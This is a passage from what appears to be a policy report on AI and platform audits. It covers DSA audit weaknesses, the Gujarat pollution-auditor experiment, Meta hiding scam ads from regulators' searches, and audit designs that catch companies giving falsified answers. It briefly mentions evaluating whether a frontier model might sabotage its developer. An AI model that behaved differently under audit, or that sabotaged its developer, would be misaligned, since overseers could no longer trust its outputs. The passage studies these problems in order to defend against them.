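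Auditors found the most fault with concrete duties. They gave a negative opinion on Article 16(5) in 43 per cent of the 2025 reports. That article requires a platform to promptly tell people who report illegal content what it decided and how to contest the decision. Auditors gave no negative opinions on recommender systems, the algorithms that select what users see.

Platforms may have improved, but the first reports suggest another explanation. In its audit of YouTube, the accounting firm EY declined to give any assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". EY's reason was that algorithms may contain biases and may not work as intended, though these risks are also a reason to examine them. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found similar statements by KPMG and Deloitte and called them a white flag.

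The auditors also let platforms define their own duties. EY agreed with Meta that it would not interpret the law, so its audit of Facebook quotes the legal text and adds Meta's definitions where they exist. The law requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Facebook defines "frequently" as seven violations in a year, and the penalty starts at a 24-hour block. EY could check whether Facebook followed that rule, but it did not assess whether seven was a reasonable number.

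### Audits that stop where an investigation starts

In its first report on Facebook, EY also gave no opinion on 14 provisions, because the Commission was investigating them and might hold evidence that EY had not seen. KPMG skipped six provisions for TikTok on similar grounds. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that allows this, and notes that EY said Facebook had cooperated fully. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement*, Albert (2025) traces the practice to guidance from an industry group and suspects that auditors fear being sued if the Commission later contradicts them.

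Three of the provisions that EY skipped come from Article 16, which covers how users report illegal content. In December 2026, two years after that audit, Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026) said that Meta had to make such reporting easier on Facebook and Instagram. An auditor's opinion in 2024 might have given Meta reason to act sooner.

FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, did not follow the industry guidance. It gave negative opinions on how X assessed and reduced risks to society, although the Commission was already investigating both. For example, X claimed to have separately assessed the risks from its use of data but never produced the assessment. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, saying they might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision, and hired another firm, BDO, for the next round.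 BDO withheld its opinion wherever the Commission was investigating and gave no negative opinions on individual obligations.

Changing auditors is legal, and some EU audit rules require it to stop auditors from growing too close to their clients. FTI may have found more problems because X complied less than other platforms. But whatever X's motive was, other auditors could see that FTI had criticized X and then lost it as a client.

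Platforms have since published a third round of reports. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes them as legalistic, long and often hard to understand. Its publisher, Tech Policy Press, has built a tool that lets people ask an AI assistant questions about the reports.

### Researchers' access under Article 40

Article 40 of the DSA gives outside researchers two ways to study a platform without being hired by it. Qualifying researchers can get public data, such as posts and view counts, directly from the platform. For non-public data, they apply to a national authority, which checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. The platform may object that access would expose trade secrets, but it must propose an alternative, and the authority decides. The researchers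 must publish their results free of charge.

The second round of audits could show very little about researchers' access to non-public data, because the rules for it took effect only on 29 October 2025. KPMG reports that platforms had procedures ready but received no requests in the audit period, and auditors marked these duties as not applicable in about half the audits. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* describes the portal through which researchers now apply.

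The duty to give researchers access to public data was older, and the auditors and the Commission judged compliance with it very differently. No auditor gave a negative opinion on any part of Article 40 in 2025, though auditors reached no conclusion on public data in about a quarter of the reports. In October 2025 the Commission took the preliminary view that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok made researchers go through burdensome procedures that often left them with partial or unreliable data. That December it fined X €120 million, partly because X's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves.

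In July 2026, the Commission approved X's plan to comply (MediaPost, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, 2026). X is still challenging the fine, and the US government has announced that it will join the case on X's side (Law360, *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*).

### The Gujarat experiment

When a company picks and pays its own auditor, the auditor may lose the client by reporting faults and gain others by being known for leniency. The size of this effect is hard to measure because outsiders rarely know what an honest audit would have found. The best evidence comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which describes a two-year experiment at factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, run with the state's pollution regulator.

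The factories had to submit a yearly pollution audit from a private firm that they chose and paid. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The researchers randomly put about half of 473 plants into a new system:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
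2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more. Pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. The new system cut these false reports by 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come only from selecting more honest firms.

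A companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), shows that the false readings tended to be just below the limit. Under the old system, 73 per cent of auditors' readings for soot and dust from boilers were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. When the engineers measured the same group of plants, only 19 per cent of their readings were in that range.

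Pollution from factories in the new system also fell by a modest average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. These plants were most at risk of the regulator's harshest penalties, which it reserved for readings far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Non-experimental evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped. The reform did not make more plants submit audits, and about 30 per cent of plants in the new system failed to submit one in each of the two years. In a parallel experiment, the regulator more than doubled its own inspections of some plants. It issued more warnings, but pollution did not fall significantly.

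Duflo and colleagues estimated that the new system cost about $580 more per plant per year, including $180 for the repeat checks. They valued the cut in pollution at $7,275 per plant but considered that estimate tentative.

### How far the result applies to AI

A pollution reading has a unit, a legal limit and a standard method, so if two laboratories get very different numbers from the same chimney, something has probably gone wrong. The closest equivalent in AI is probably an impact ratio under Local Law 144. A second auditor could recalculate the ratio from the applicants' records and would immediately notice if the scores came from a random number generator. An auditor could also check the lender's approval rates this way, once the supervisor had chosen a measure of fairness.

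It would work less well for the DSA's duty to reduce risks to public debate, or for judging whether a frontier model might sabotage its developer, because two careful auditors could disagree and nobody could say which was more accurate. Paying auditors for agreement with a second opinion might also encourage them to stick to conventional methods. METR, whose reviews relied partly on methods it had to devise itself, might have done badly under such a scheme.

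Assigning auditors at random would also be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, which had hundreds of similar plants and dozens of certified audit firms. There are only a few frontier AI developers, and few evaluators can examine their models, so random assignment might pick an auditor who lacked the skills or had recently seen a rival's secrets.

Large accounting firms may be less likely to falsify results. Duflo and colleagues left Gujarat's biggest plants out of their study and speculate that the large institutions that audit those plants care more about their reputation. Critics of the DSA audits mostly accuse the firms of avoiding judgement rather than making up results. Rechecking audit results would expose false numbers but would not make an auditor give an opinion on a recommender system.

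In Gujarat, though, honest reports probably led to cleaner factories because the regulator punished heavy polluters. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio for New York to enforce. Better auditors there would tell applicants more, but employers could lawfully keep using the same tools unless someone sued them under another law.

### Proposed remedies

Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme for auditors of frontier AI, with several tiers and endorsements for particular specialities. Accreditation could keep out incompetent auditors, but Gujarat's experience suggests that it won't fix the conflict of interest. Many auditors there submitted false reports even though they had to meet technical standards and renew their certificates every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

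The same paper calls for cooling-off periods, during which people who leave an AI company could not audit it and auditors could not take a job there. This would discourage auditors from going easy on a future employer. It might also exclude some of the best-qualified people, since the field has so few experts, and it does not address fees. To address fees, Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

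A common fund is the most promising of these options, given the results of the Gujarat experiment. AI companies could pay a levy into the fund, and a public body could choose each auditor and set a fee that covers the cost of the work. Because so few auditors are qualified, the body would probably have to match them to companies by expertise and exclude those with recent ties to the company being audited. No company could then reward a favorable report or dismiss a critical auditor.

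Auditors also need oversight. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the US created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002. This nonprofit decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, which would set standards approved by the government and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so an overseer reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it.

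An overseer would have to repeat some of the audit work, as the engineers did in Gujarat, because reading reports would not reveal what an auditor had missed. Its powers should probably extend to subcontractors, since DSA auditors may hire outside experts on matters such as algorithms. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) cites research showing that lead auditors struggle to supervise contractors even in financial audits.

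Uninvited auditors need legal protection more than accreditation. A "safe harbour" would shield researchers from lawsuits and account bans if they tested a system in good faith and followed accepted practice. Brundage and colleagues want it to be narrow so that people who cause harm remain liable. Someone other than the company would have to judge good faith, because if Facebook had been the judge, it could still have shut out the New York University researchers.

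New York could make some cheaper changes immediately. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcement agency, which would post them all in one place. They also recommend requiring employers to keep old audits online and state the tool's version number. Several employers or auditors had posted a new audit at the old one's web address, which erased the earlier record.

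### Audits as public relations

A weak audit can do harm if a company uses it to reassure people, a practice that critics call "audit washing". One maker of hiring software said its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". The public version of the audit did not include the number of applicants in each group or whether any were missing. Another auditor announced whether tools had "passed", and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. A certificate like this might be worse than no audit, because applicants and regulators may stop asking questions.

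Defenders of mandatory audits can reply that even a weak audit gives people something to improve. Holznagel, though highly critical, values the first DSA reports because they revealed how platforms interpret the law. For example, they disclosed Facebook's threshold of seven violations, which allowed people outside Meta to object to it. In New York, employers had posted their audits, so the Comptroller could check them and show how poor the city's reviews were.

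This reply is right about what is possible, but audits do not become stricter automatically. According to Albert, auditors in the second DSA round again withheld opinions where the Commission was investigating, and by December 2025 the Commission had not told them whether this was allowed. It could settle the question with short guidance. Regulators could also require any company that advertises an audit to say in the same place who paid for it and what the auditor did not examine.

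## Detecting companies that behave differently under audit

Even an independent, well-paid auditor can reach the wrong conclusion if the company knows which cases the auditor will check. In December 2025, Reuters described internal documents showing how Meta used such knowledge in Japan. Japanese regulators had become upset in 2024 about large numbers of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, some with fake celebrity endorsements made by AI. Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify the identity of all its advertisers. It estimated that verifying them worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8 per cent of its revenue.

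The regulators were searching Meta's Ad Library, a public database of its ads, and one document called this a "simple test" of how well Meta was tackling scams. Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used to find fraudulent ads. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted fraudulent-looking ads from both the library and Meta's platforms. They aimed to make problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". By the last week they found fewer than 100 such ads, and in the last four days they found none.

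A prominent legislator said that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not impose the rule. The documents do not prove that the cleaner searches caused that decision, and the responsible ministry declined to comment. Meta then used the method in other countries, with keyword lists "meant to mimic what regulators may search for".

Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, replied that this was not misleading because Meta had removed the ads from its systems altogether. He added that fewer scam ads in the library meant fewer on the platform, and that user reports of scams had fallen by 50 per cent in a year. Meta did delete the ads, which presumably protected some people. But regulators can use library searches to estimate how common scams are only if those searches are a fair sample, and they stopped being one when staff deleted scam ads that appeared under the regulators' own search terms.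 Verification would have affected ads under every search term. In Meta's own tests, it immediately cut scam ads by up to 29 per cent in markets that required it.

EU regulators have since used a wider range of evidence. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), dated 3 December, cites public evidence, Meta's answers to requests for information and complaints passed on by three national authorities. The Commission provisionally concluded that Meta had not properly assessed the risk of scam ads or done enough to reduce it, and suggested advertiser verification as one remedy. It did not accuse Meta of cleaning up searches. According to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026), Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it had removed 159 million scam ads in the past year.

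### Improving the check instead of the system

A company that can tell when it is being checked can improve its result without improving its system as much. In Japan, the ads that regulators would have found did at least disappear. An AI company could go further and give auditors different answers from those it gives customers, who would then gain nothing from the audit. Researchers call this "fairwashing" when it hides discrimination. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) points out that regulators currently have to announce audits in advance, which gives companies time to prepare.

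A published measure can create the same problem even if the company answers every question truthfully. Suppose a regulator uses a detector to score the harm in each post a platform recommends, and approves the platform if the average score is low. Two posts may express the same hatred in different words and get different scores. The platform could lower its average by recommending the lower-scoring wording, and users would see as much hatred as before.

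Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, propose grouping posts that mean the same thing and giving each post the highest harm score in its group. In their synthetic example, a platform passes if the average score of its recommendations is at most 0.20. One harmful post scores only 0.10, so a platform could recommend nothing else and pass. After the correction, every harmful post scores at least 0.85, so a platform that passes can devote at most 0.20/0.85, or about 24 per cent, of its recommendations to harmful posts. The regulator has to define the groups in advance, and the guarantee does not cover wordings it leaves out. The method also doesn't help if the company lies about what it recommends.

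### How few false answers are enough

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate how much a company has to lie to pass an audit and how likely the auditor is to notice. Their model covers systems that answer yes or no, such as one that approves or refuses loans. It uses these quantities:

- d, the demographic parity gap, is the difference between two groups' approval rates.
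- ε, the tolerance, is the largest gap the auditor will accept.
- n<sub>min</sub> is the number of audited cases from the smaller group.

Changing one answer in a group of 100 changes that group's approval rate by one percentage point, while in a group of 1,000 it changes the rate by a tenth of a point. The cheapest way to shrink the gap is therefore to falsify answers for the smaller group. To get the gap down to the tolerance, the company must falsify at least

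m = (d − ε) × n<sub>min</sub>

answers, rounded up. If an auditor checks 400 cases from two equal groups, two false answers can hide an excess of 0.01.

To catch such lies, the auditor can include canary queries, or canaries, which are questions whose true answers the auditor already knows. In the hypothetical lender's case, a canary could be the application of a real customer who has shown the auditor the lender's decision. If the lender then reports a different decision, the auditor has evidence of falsification. With n audited cases and k canaries, the chance that at least one canary exposes the company is

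1 − (1 − qm/n)<sup>k</sup>

where q is the probability that the company fails to recognise a canary. A given canary has a chance of m/n of being among the falsified answers, but it helps only if the company hasn't recognised and avoided it.

Suppose the supervisor audits 10,000 of the lender's applications, half from each group. The tolerance is 0.05 and the true gap is 0.08, so the lender must falsify 0.03 × 5,000 = 150 answers to pass. The supervisor has 20 canaries, and q is 0.8. Each canary has a 1.2 per cent chance of exposing the lender (0.8 × 150/10,000), and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.988<sup>20</sup>, or about 21 per cent.

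A 20 per cent risk of being caught might deter the lender if the penalty for false answers were high enough. The supervisor could raise the risk to 70 per cent with 100 canaries, but it would have to verify each one independently. It would also have to know which version of the model had decided each case, because an honest lender might give a different answer after an update.

### Hiding the audit among other cases

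Godinot and colleagues propose making the company answer many more cases than the auditor will examine, without letting it learn which ones matter. They use private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading an entry in a database without revealing which entry it is. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The supervisor and the lender agree on a pool of 50,000 applications.
2. The lender answers all of them, recording 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. It sends the supervisor a digital fingerprint of the answers, so that it cannot change them later unnoticed.
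3. The supervisor chooses 10,000 applications at random. To get one answer, it sends an encrypted list with a 1 in that application's position and a 0 in every other position.
4. The lender multiplies each number in the list by the matching answer and adds up the results. The encryption lets it do this arithmetic without being able to read the list.
5. The supervisor decrypts the total. The zeros have cancelled out all the other answers, so the total is the answer it wanted.

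The lender never learns which applications the supervisor chose, and the supervisor gets no more answers than in an ordinary audit, which limits what the supervisor could reveal about the model. Retrieval is also fast. In the paper's tests, one retrieval took about a millisecond from a database large enough for a million yes-or-no answers. At that speed, 10,000 retrievals would take about 11 seconds, apart from the initial setup. Running a small credit model on the whole pool would take very little compute, though running a large language model on it could take a lot.

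The fingerprint prevents the lender from changing its answers after the audit starts. The lender could still use a fairer model to answer the whole pool than the one it uses for customers, so the supervisor also needs canaries.

### How much hiding the audit adds

The lender now has to falsify answers across the whole pool, and it can't be sure how the random sample will turn out. If it reduces the gap in the pool to exactly 0.05, the gap in the sample is about as likely to be above the tolerance as below it. To pass more reliably, the lender has to over-correct. For a chance of at least 1 − δ of passing, Godinot and colleagues calculate that it is enough to falsify

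m = (d − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n<sub>min</sub>)) × N<sub>min</sub>

answers, where N<sub>min</sub> is the size of the smaller group in the pool. For a 95 per cent chance of passing, δ is 0.05, and the square root gives a safety margin of about 0.042. The lender then falsifies (0.03 + 0.042) × 25,000, or about 1,797 answers, and reduces its gap in the pool from 0.08 to below 0.01. The 20 canaries catch it about 44 per cent of the time.

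Hiding the audit may be less effective than this doubling in the chance of detection suggests. Godinot and colleagues prove that 1,797 false answers are enough for the lender, but it may need fewer, so the proof doesn't establish their claim that the protocol "forces" a deceptive company to change many more answers. A tighter formula in their appendix gives 1,687, and a standard normal approximation, with approval rates near one half, suggests that about 1,120 would be enough.

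| Audit of the lender | False answers | Share of all answers | Chance that canaries catch the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open audit of 10,000 cases | 150 | 1.5% | 21% |
| Hidden among 50,000, even odds of passing | 750 | 1.5% | 21% |
| Hidden, 95% chance of passing, normal approximation | about 1,120 | 2.2% | 30% |
| Hidden, 95% chance, tighter formula | 1,687 | 3.4% | 42% |
| Hidden, 95% chance, main formula | 1,797 | 3.6% | 44% |

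The chance that canaries detect false answers depends on the share of answers that are false, so enlarging the pool does not help by itself. Of the 1,797 false answers, 750 arise only because the pool is five times the size of the open audit. All of the gain in detection comes from the other 1,047, which provide the safety margin. A larger audit needs a smaller margin because large samples vary less. With 100,000 audited cases hidden among 500,000, the main formula gives a detection rate of only about 29 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for an open audit.

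If the lender keeps no safety margin, the canaries catch it no more often than before, but it fails about half its audits because the measured gap is too large. The best overall measure is therefore the lender's chance of passing without being caught. This chance is about 79 per cent in the open audit and, under the normal approximation, at most about 66 per cent in the hidden audit, whatever margin the lender chooses. That improvement is useful and takes 11 seconds of computing, but the supervisor would gain more by doubling its canaries to 40, which would cut the chance in an open audit to about 62 per cent.

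### Results on three datasets

Godinot and colleagues tested their approach on credit card customer records, the data ProPublica used to examine COMPAS, and HateDay, a collection of posts from one day on Twitter. They trained a model on each dataset and simulated a company that wanted to hide half of its gap. The auditor always examined half of the pool. The results below are for 50 canaries.

| Data and groups compared | Smaller group's share of the pool | True gap | Detection, open audit | Detection, hidden audit |
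|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards, by gender | 40% | 0.028 | 20% | 36% |
| Credit cards, by marital status | 46% | 0.009 | 8% | 15% |
| COMPAS, by race | 34% | 0.164 | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, by gender | 19% | 0.148 | 44% | 68% |
| HateDay, by language | 8% | 0.008 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The paper reports that hiding the audit often roughly doubled the chance of detection, but this doubling follows from how the authors set up the comparison. In all seven comparisons, the safety margin in their formula is larger than the tolerance, so no amount of falsification could satisfy the formula. They assumed that the company would then remove its entire gap, whereas in the open audit it removed only half. Removing the whole gap takes twice the share of false answers, so each canary was twice as likely to expose the company. A real company might not over-correct so much.

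Both methods did poorly on HateDay. The gap was less than one percentage point and the smaller group was 8 per cent of the pool, so the company needed only seven false answers among 18,225 in the open audit. Even 50 canaries would almost always miss them.

The lender's case shows how much group size matters. If the smaller group provided 1,000 of the 10,000 audited applications instead of 5,000, the lender could hide the same excess with 30 false answers. The chance that 20 canaries would catch it would then be about 5 per cent. Hiding the audit would raise that chance to about 12 per cent if the lender removed its whole gap. Godinot and colleagues recommend sampling so that no group is much smaller than another. This is easy for a group that makes up a tenth of applicants, but there may not be enough real cases from a very small minority, whose members may most need the protection.

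### Tests that look like ordinary use

An auditor can also conceal the whole audit. In the Gujarat pollution experiment, engineers arrived unannounced to repeat some of the auditors' readings. An AI auditor could send its questions as an ordinary customer would, and the company couldn't give them special treatment unless it recognised them.

However, such an auditor needs many realistic cases, such as patient records or job applications, and these often contain private information that hospitals and employers can't share. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) propose that many organisations each test a model with their own cases and share only four totals, which are the number of cases tested from each of two groups and the number in each group that got a positive decision. Adding up these totals gives the same gap between the groups that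 one auditor with all the cases would find.

The organisations then have to trust one another, because one of them might work for the company and report invented totals. In a test with 20 honest auditors and a true gap of 0.23, two dishonest auditors could move the estimate into the range that counted as fair. The usual defence is to discard unusual reports, but this can also discard honest totals from a hospital with unusual patients.

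Biswas and colleagues instead divide the audit into rounds with a fixed number of questions, and compare each auditor's totals with its own earlier ones. An honest auditor's results stay fairly consistent because it keeps drawing from the same set of cases, while a dishonest one has to keep adjusting its totals to offset everyone else's. When the other auditors notice this, they give it less weight. This reduced the error by up to 78 per cent on average compared with no defence. Even when 49 per cent of the auditors were dishonest, a moderately or very unfair model never passed. Models close to the limit were harder to judge, because a small error could change the verdict.

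These results assume that dishonest auditors do not coordinate with each other and that the company cannot distinguish audit questions from normal traffic. Either assumption may be false. The second is plausible for a hospital that already sends the model its patients' records, but less plausible for a supervisor that invents loan applicants, because a lender checks identities and credit histories.

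### Knowledge the company lacks

An auditor who has to announce the audit can still keep some knowledge private. In the method that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues examined in 2025, the auditor collects cases with known correct outcomes and works out how many errors a competent model should make on them. A company that falsifies answers to close a gap between groups will usually get more of these cases wrong, so the auditor suspects manipulation if there are too many errors.

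The auditor must not use a public dataset for this, because the company could use it to learn what the auditor expects. The paper proves that a company with this knowledge can always find answers that look both fair and honest, as long as such answers exist. If none existed, the audit would be pointless, because the auditor could declare the company unfair without asking it anything.

Keeping the dataset secret helps only to a limited extent. The researchers trained models to predict whether people in US census data had a job, and to recognise features such as a smile in photographs of celebrities. The simulated companies could conceal gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. The researchers then increased the number of cases the auditor had, up to 5,000. The gap a company could hide fell to zero for recognising smiles, but companies could still hide some of it in the other three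 combinations of task and model that the researchers plotted.

Prior knowledge is more useful for tasks with clear answers than for credit. Smiles are easy to recognise, so competent models make few errors and false answers stand out. Loan defaults are much harder to predict. The credit card models that Godinot and colleagues trained were right only about 82 per cent of the time, so a few more errors would hardly have looked suspicious. The lender's supervisor would also have no repayment records for refused applicants.

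### Comparing audit answers with customers' answers

If a supervisor can find out what a lender told its customers, it can compare those answers with the ones the lender gave during the audit. This directly tests whether the lender behaves differently under audit, and the supervisor doesn't need to know the right answers.

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023, since revised) proves that an auditor who relies only on a company's audit interface cannot detect manipulated answers that meet the fairness threshold. Asking more questions doesn't help, because the company can keep its false answers consistent. The paper cites differences that researchers found between TikTok's interface for researchers and its public site during the 2024 European elections, and similar inconsistencies in Meta's advertising data.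 These differences do not prove intent, but nobody would have noticed them with only one source.

The second source rarely records exactly the same information as the audit interface. A public website may show a person's name, while the audit interface records their sex. In the paper's method, the auditor estimates how often the two sources would disagree if the company were honest, and looks for more disagreement than that. In the paper's experiment, the auditor guessed people's sex from their names and was right 94.2 per cent of the time. In 127 comparisons, the auditor would therefore expect about seven mismatches from an honest company and about 19 from one that had falsified a tenth of the answers. With 750 questions in total, including these 127 comparisons, the auditor detected manipulation 70 per cent of the time.

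The auditor must get the expected error rate from an independent source such as a census. A company that supplied the rate itself could exaggerate it and explain away its false answers as noise. The auditor also needs access to what users see, which may be hard to get. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) concerns inadequate access to public data of this kind.

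In the lender's case, this is probably the best of these defences. The supervisor could ask a random sample of applicants for their decision letters and compare them with the lender's answers in the audit. Each letter would serve as a canary, and the supervisor could collect hundreds without judging who deserved a loan. If loan officers sometimes overrule the model, the supervisor would also need the model's original scores from the lender's logs, and would have to check those logs against the letters.

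Garcia Bourrée and colleagues recommend judging fairness and honesty separately. A lender that treats two groups alike may still submit altered answers, which would give the supervisor reason to distrust its other records. If a lender answers truthfully but has an unlawful gap between the groups, the supervisor could use those answers to work out what to fix.

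## Continuous monitoring after release and inspectors on site

Even an honest and thorough audit describes a system only as it was when the auditor examined it. A week later the software company may update the loan model, the lender may move its cut-off, or a recession may change who applies. The report stays on the company's website even though parts of it are no longer true.

### When an audit expires

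Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions each finding depends on, and want the finding to lapse automatically when any of these conditions stops holding. In the hypothetical lender's case, an auditor might write that the error rates apply to version 3.2 of the model, with a cut-off of 620, as long as most applicants come from regions the training data covered. When the lender installs version 3.3, the finding lapses, even if nobody has shown the new version is worse.

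The paper proposes checking things more often the faster they can change. Auditors would periodically review in depth things that change slowly, such as how a company is run and how seriously its staff take safety. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Automated checks would run continuously on things that can change overnight, such as a model's settings or the answers it gives through its programming interface.

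Checks on different schedules make up for one another's weaknesses. METR spent about 28 person-weeks on its autumn assessment of Anthropic, and nobody could repeat that for every update. An automated check takes little effort and can show when an auditor should return. But if the company decides which updates are major enough to trigger a review, it can avoid one by splitting a large change into several small ones. A trigger based on measured behaviour, such as a three-point change in the approval rate, would be harder to avoid.

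### What automated checks measure and who holds the logs

Much of the monitoring of a chatbot is scanning conversations. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes several layers of scanning. Filters and fast classifiers screen requests and answers in real time, and slower classifiers examine what the fast ones flag. Other software periodically searches the logs for failures that the fast classifiers may miss.

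The lender's checks would look more like quality control in a factory:

| What the check measures | What a change might mean | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or unusual entries in applications | A data feed has broken, or different people are applying | Lender |
| Approval rate, overall and by group | Someone changed the model or the cut-off, or the applicants changed | Lender, if it knows the groups |
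| How often loan officers overrule the score | Officers have lost confidence in the model | Lender |
| Scores for a fixed set of invented applications | Someone changed the model or the software around it | Lender or provider |
| Missed payments | The model misjudges risk | Lender, months or years later |

Rescoring 500 invented applications every night takes seconds and would expose most unannounced updates by the next morning, but it can't show whether an update did any harm.

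Automated checks also miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Automated monitoring still did far better there than internal monitoring did in the public incident database, where it caught 5 per cent of failures, though that database leaves out faults that companies fix quietly. More monitors would catch more faults but also raise more false alarms for staff to sort through.

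When an AI system is built on another company's model, several companies hold parts of the record. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) distinguishes the host that runs the model, the company that builds an application on it, the users and the people affected. The host may know which businesses use its model, but competition and privacy concerns make it reluctant to disclose even that. The application's provider can collect data on how people use it. If a recruiter uses the application to help screen candidates, a rejected candidate may know only the result.

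Privacy limits what these companies may keep. Chat logs can contain medical questions, political opinions and an employer's secrets. EU data protection law lets a company keep personal data only as long as its purpose for using the data requires, so the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs does not let it keep all logs indefinitely. Companies can replace names with codes or store only totals, but Sidhu and colleagues cite research on attacks that re-identify people in such data.

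Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of people's chats would limit political freedom. They mention the option of monitoring usage only at businesses that deploy autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. Another precedent is the UK's Office for National Statistics, which receives anonymised payment data from credit card companies. EU law also restricts recording people's ethnic origin, so the lender's log may contain every decision but not the information a supervisor needs to compare ethnic groups.

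### How many cases someone has to read

Some faults appear only when a person reads the file. Suppose the lender's staff re-examine a random sample of decisions every week, and count an error whenever the model relied on a wrong fact or broke the lender's rules. After an update, the error rate doubles from 2 to 4 per cent.

How soon the staff notice depends on how reliable they want the check to be. Say the lender accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when the rate is still 2 per cent, and wants an 80 per cent chance of raising the alarm when the rate has really doubled. Statisticians call that second figure the power of the test. The usual approximation for the number of cases is

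n = (1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.04 × 0.96))² / (0.04 − 0.02)²

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values of the normal distribution for a 5 per cent false alarm rate and 80 per cent power. The result is 391 cases. Among these, the staff would expect about 8 errors at the old rate and 16 at the new one, and they would raise the alarm at 13.

The next table assumes that each review takes half an hour and that the lender decides 2,000 applications a week.

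| | 50 reviews a week | 400 reviews a week |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time per week | 25 hours | 200 hours |
| Time to review enough cases to notice a rise from 2% to 4% | 8 weeks | 1 week |
| Extra wrong decisions in that time | 320 | 40 |
| Time to review enough cases to notice a rise from 2% to 3% | 28 weeks | 4 weeks |

The larger programme takes 175 more staff hours a week and prevents about 280 wrong decisions each time the rate doubles. If that happens once a year, the lender uses more than 30 staff hours for each error it prevents. That seems like a lot for a loan error but very little for an error in reading a cancer scan. Because applicants bear much of the harm, the lender has little reason to choose the larger sample voluntarily, so a supervisor may have to set a minimum sample size.

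More frequent tests also produce more false alarms. A lender that tests every week can expect two or three a year, while one that tests every eight weeks can expect one about every three years. For the weekly test to produce as few false alarms, staff would have to read about 660 cases a week.

Harm to a small group takes even longer to detect. If the update harms only a group that makes up a tenth of applicants, the staff need 391 cases from that group. A random sample of 50 a week contains about five, so collecting enough would take about a year and a half. The lender could shorten this by sampling the group more heavily, but only if it knows which applicants belong to the group.

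### The provider's duty under Article 72

The AI Act leaves sample sizes to the provider. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to set up post-market monitoring in proportion to the technology and its risks. They must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its life, to judge whether it still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, they must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems.

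The provider must also write a monitoring plan, which forms part of the technical documentation, so a supervisor can demand it. For the loan model, a useful plan would name the measures, the number of cases, the threshold for an alarm and the person who must act on it. A plan that promises only regular reviews could allow a delay of eight weeks or a year and a half. From December 2027, these duties apply to stand-alone systems such as the loan model.

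Much of the data has to come from deployers. Article 72 mentions data that they "may" provide, and Article 26 requires them to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and to inform the provider where relevant. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk must tell the provider and the authority and suspend its use. A bank fulfils the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law. These provisions do not clearly oblige the bank to send the provider a weekly file of decisions and repayments, so the provider has to secure that by contract, and data protection law limits what the bank may send.

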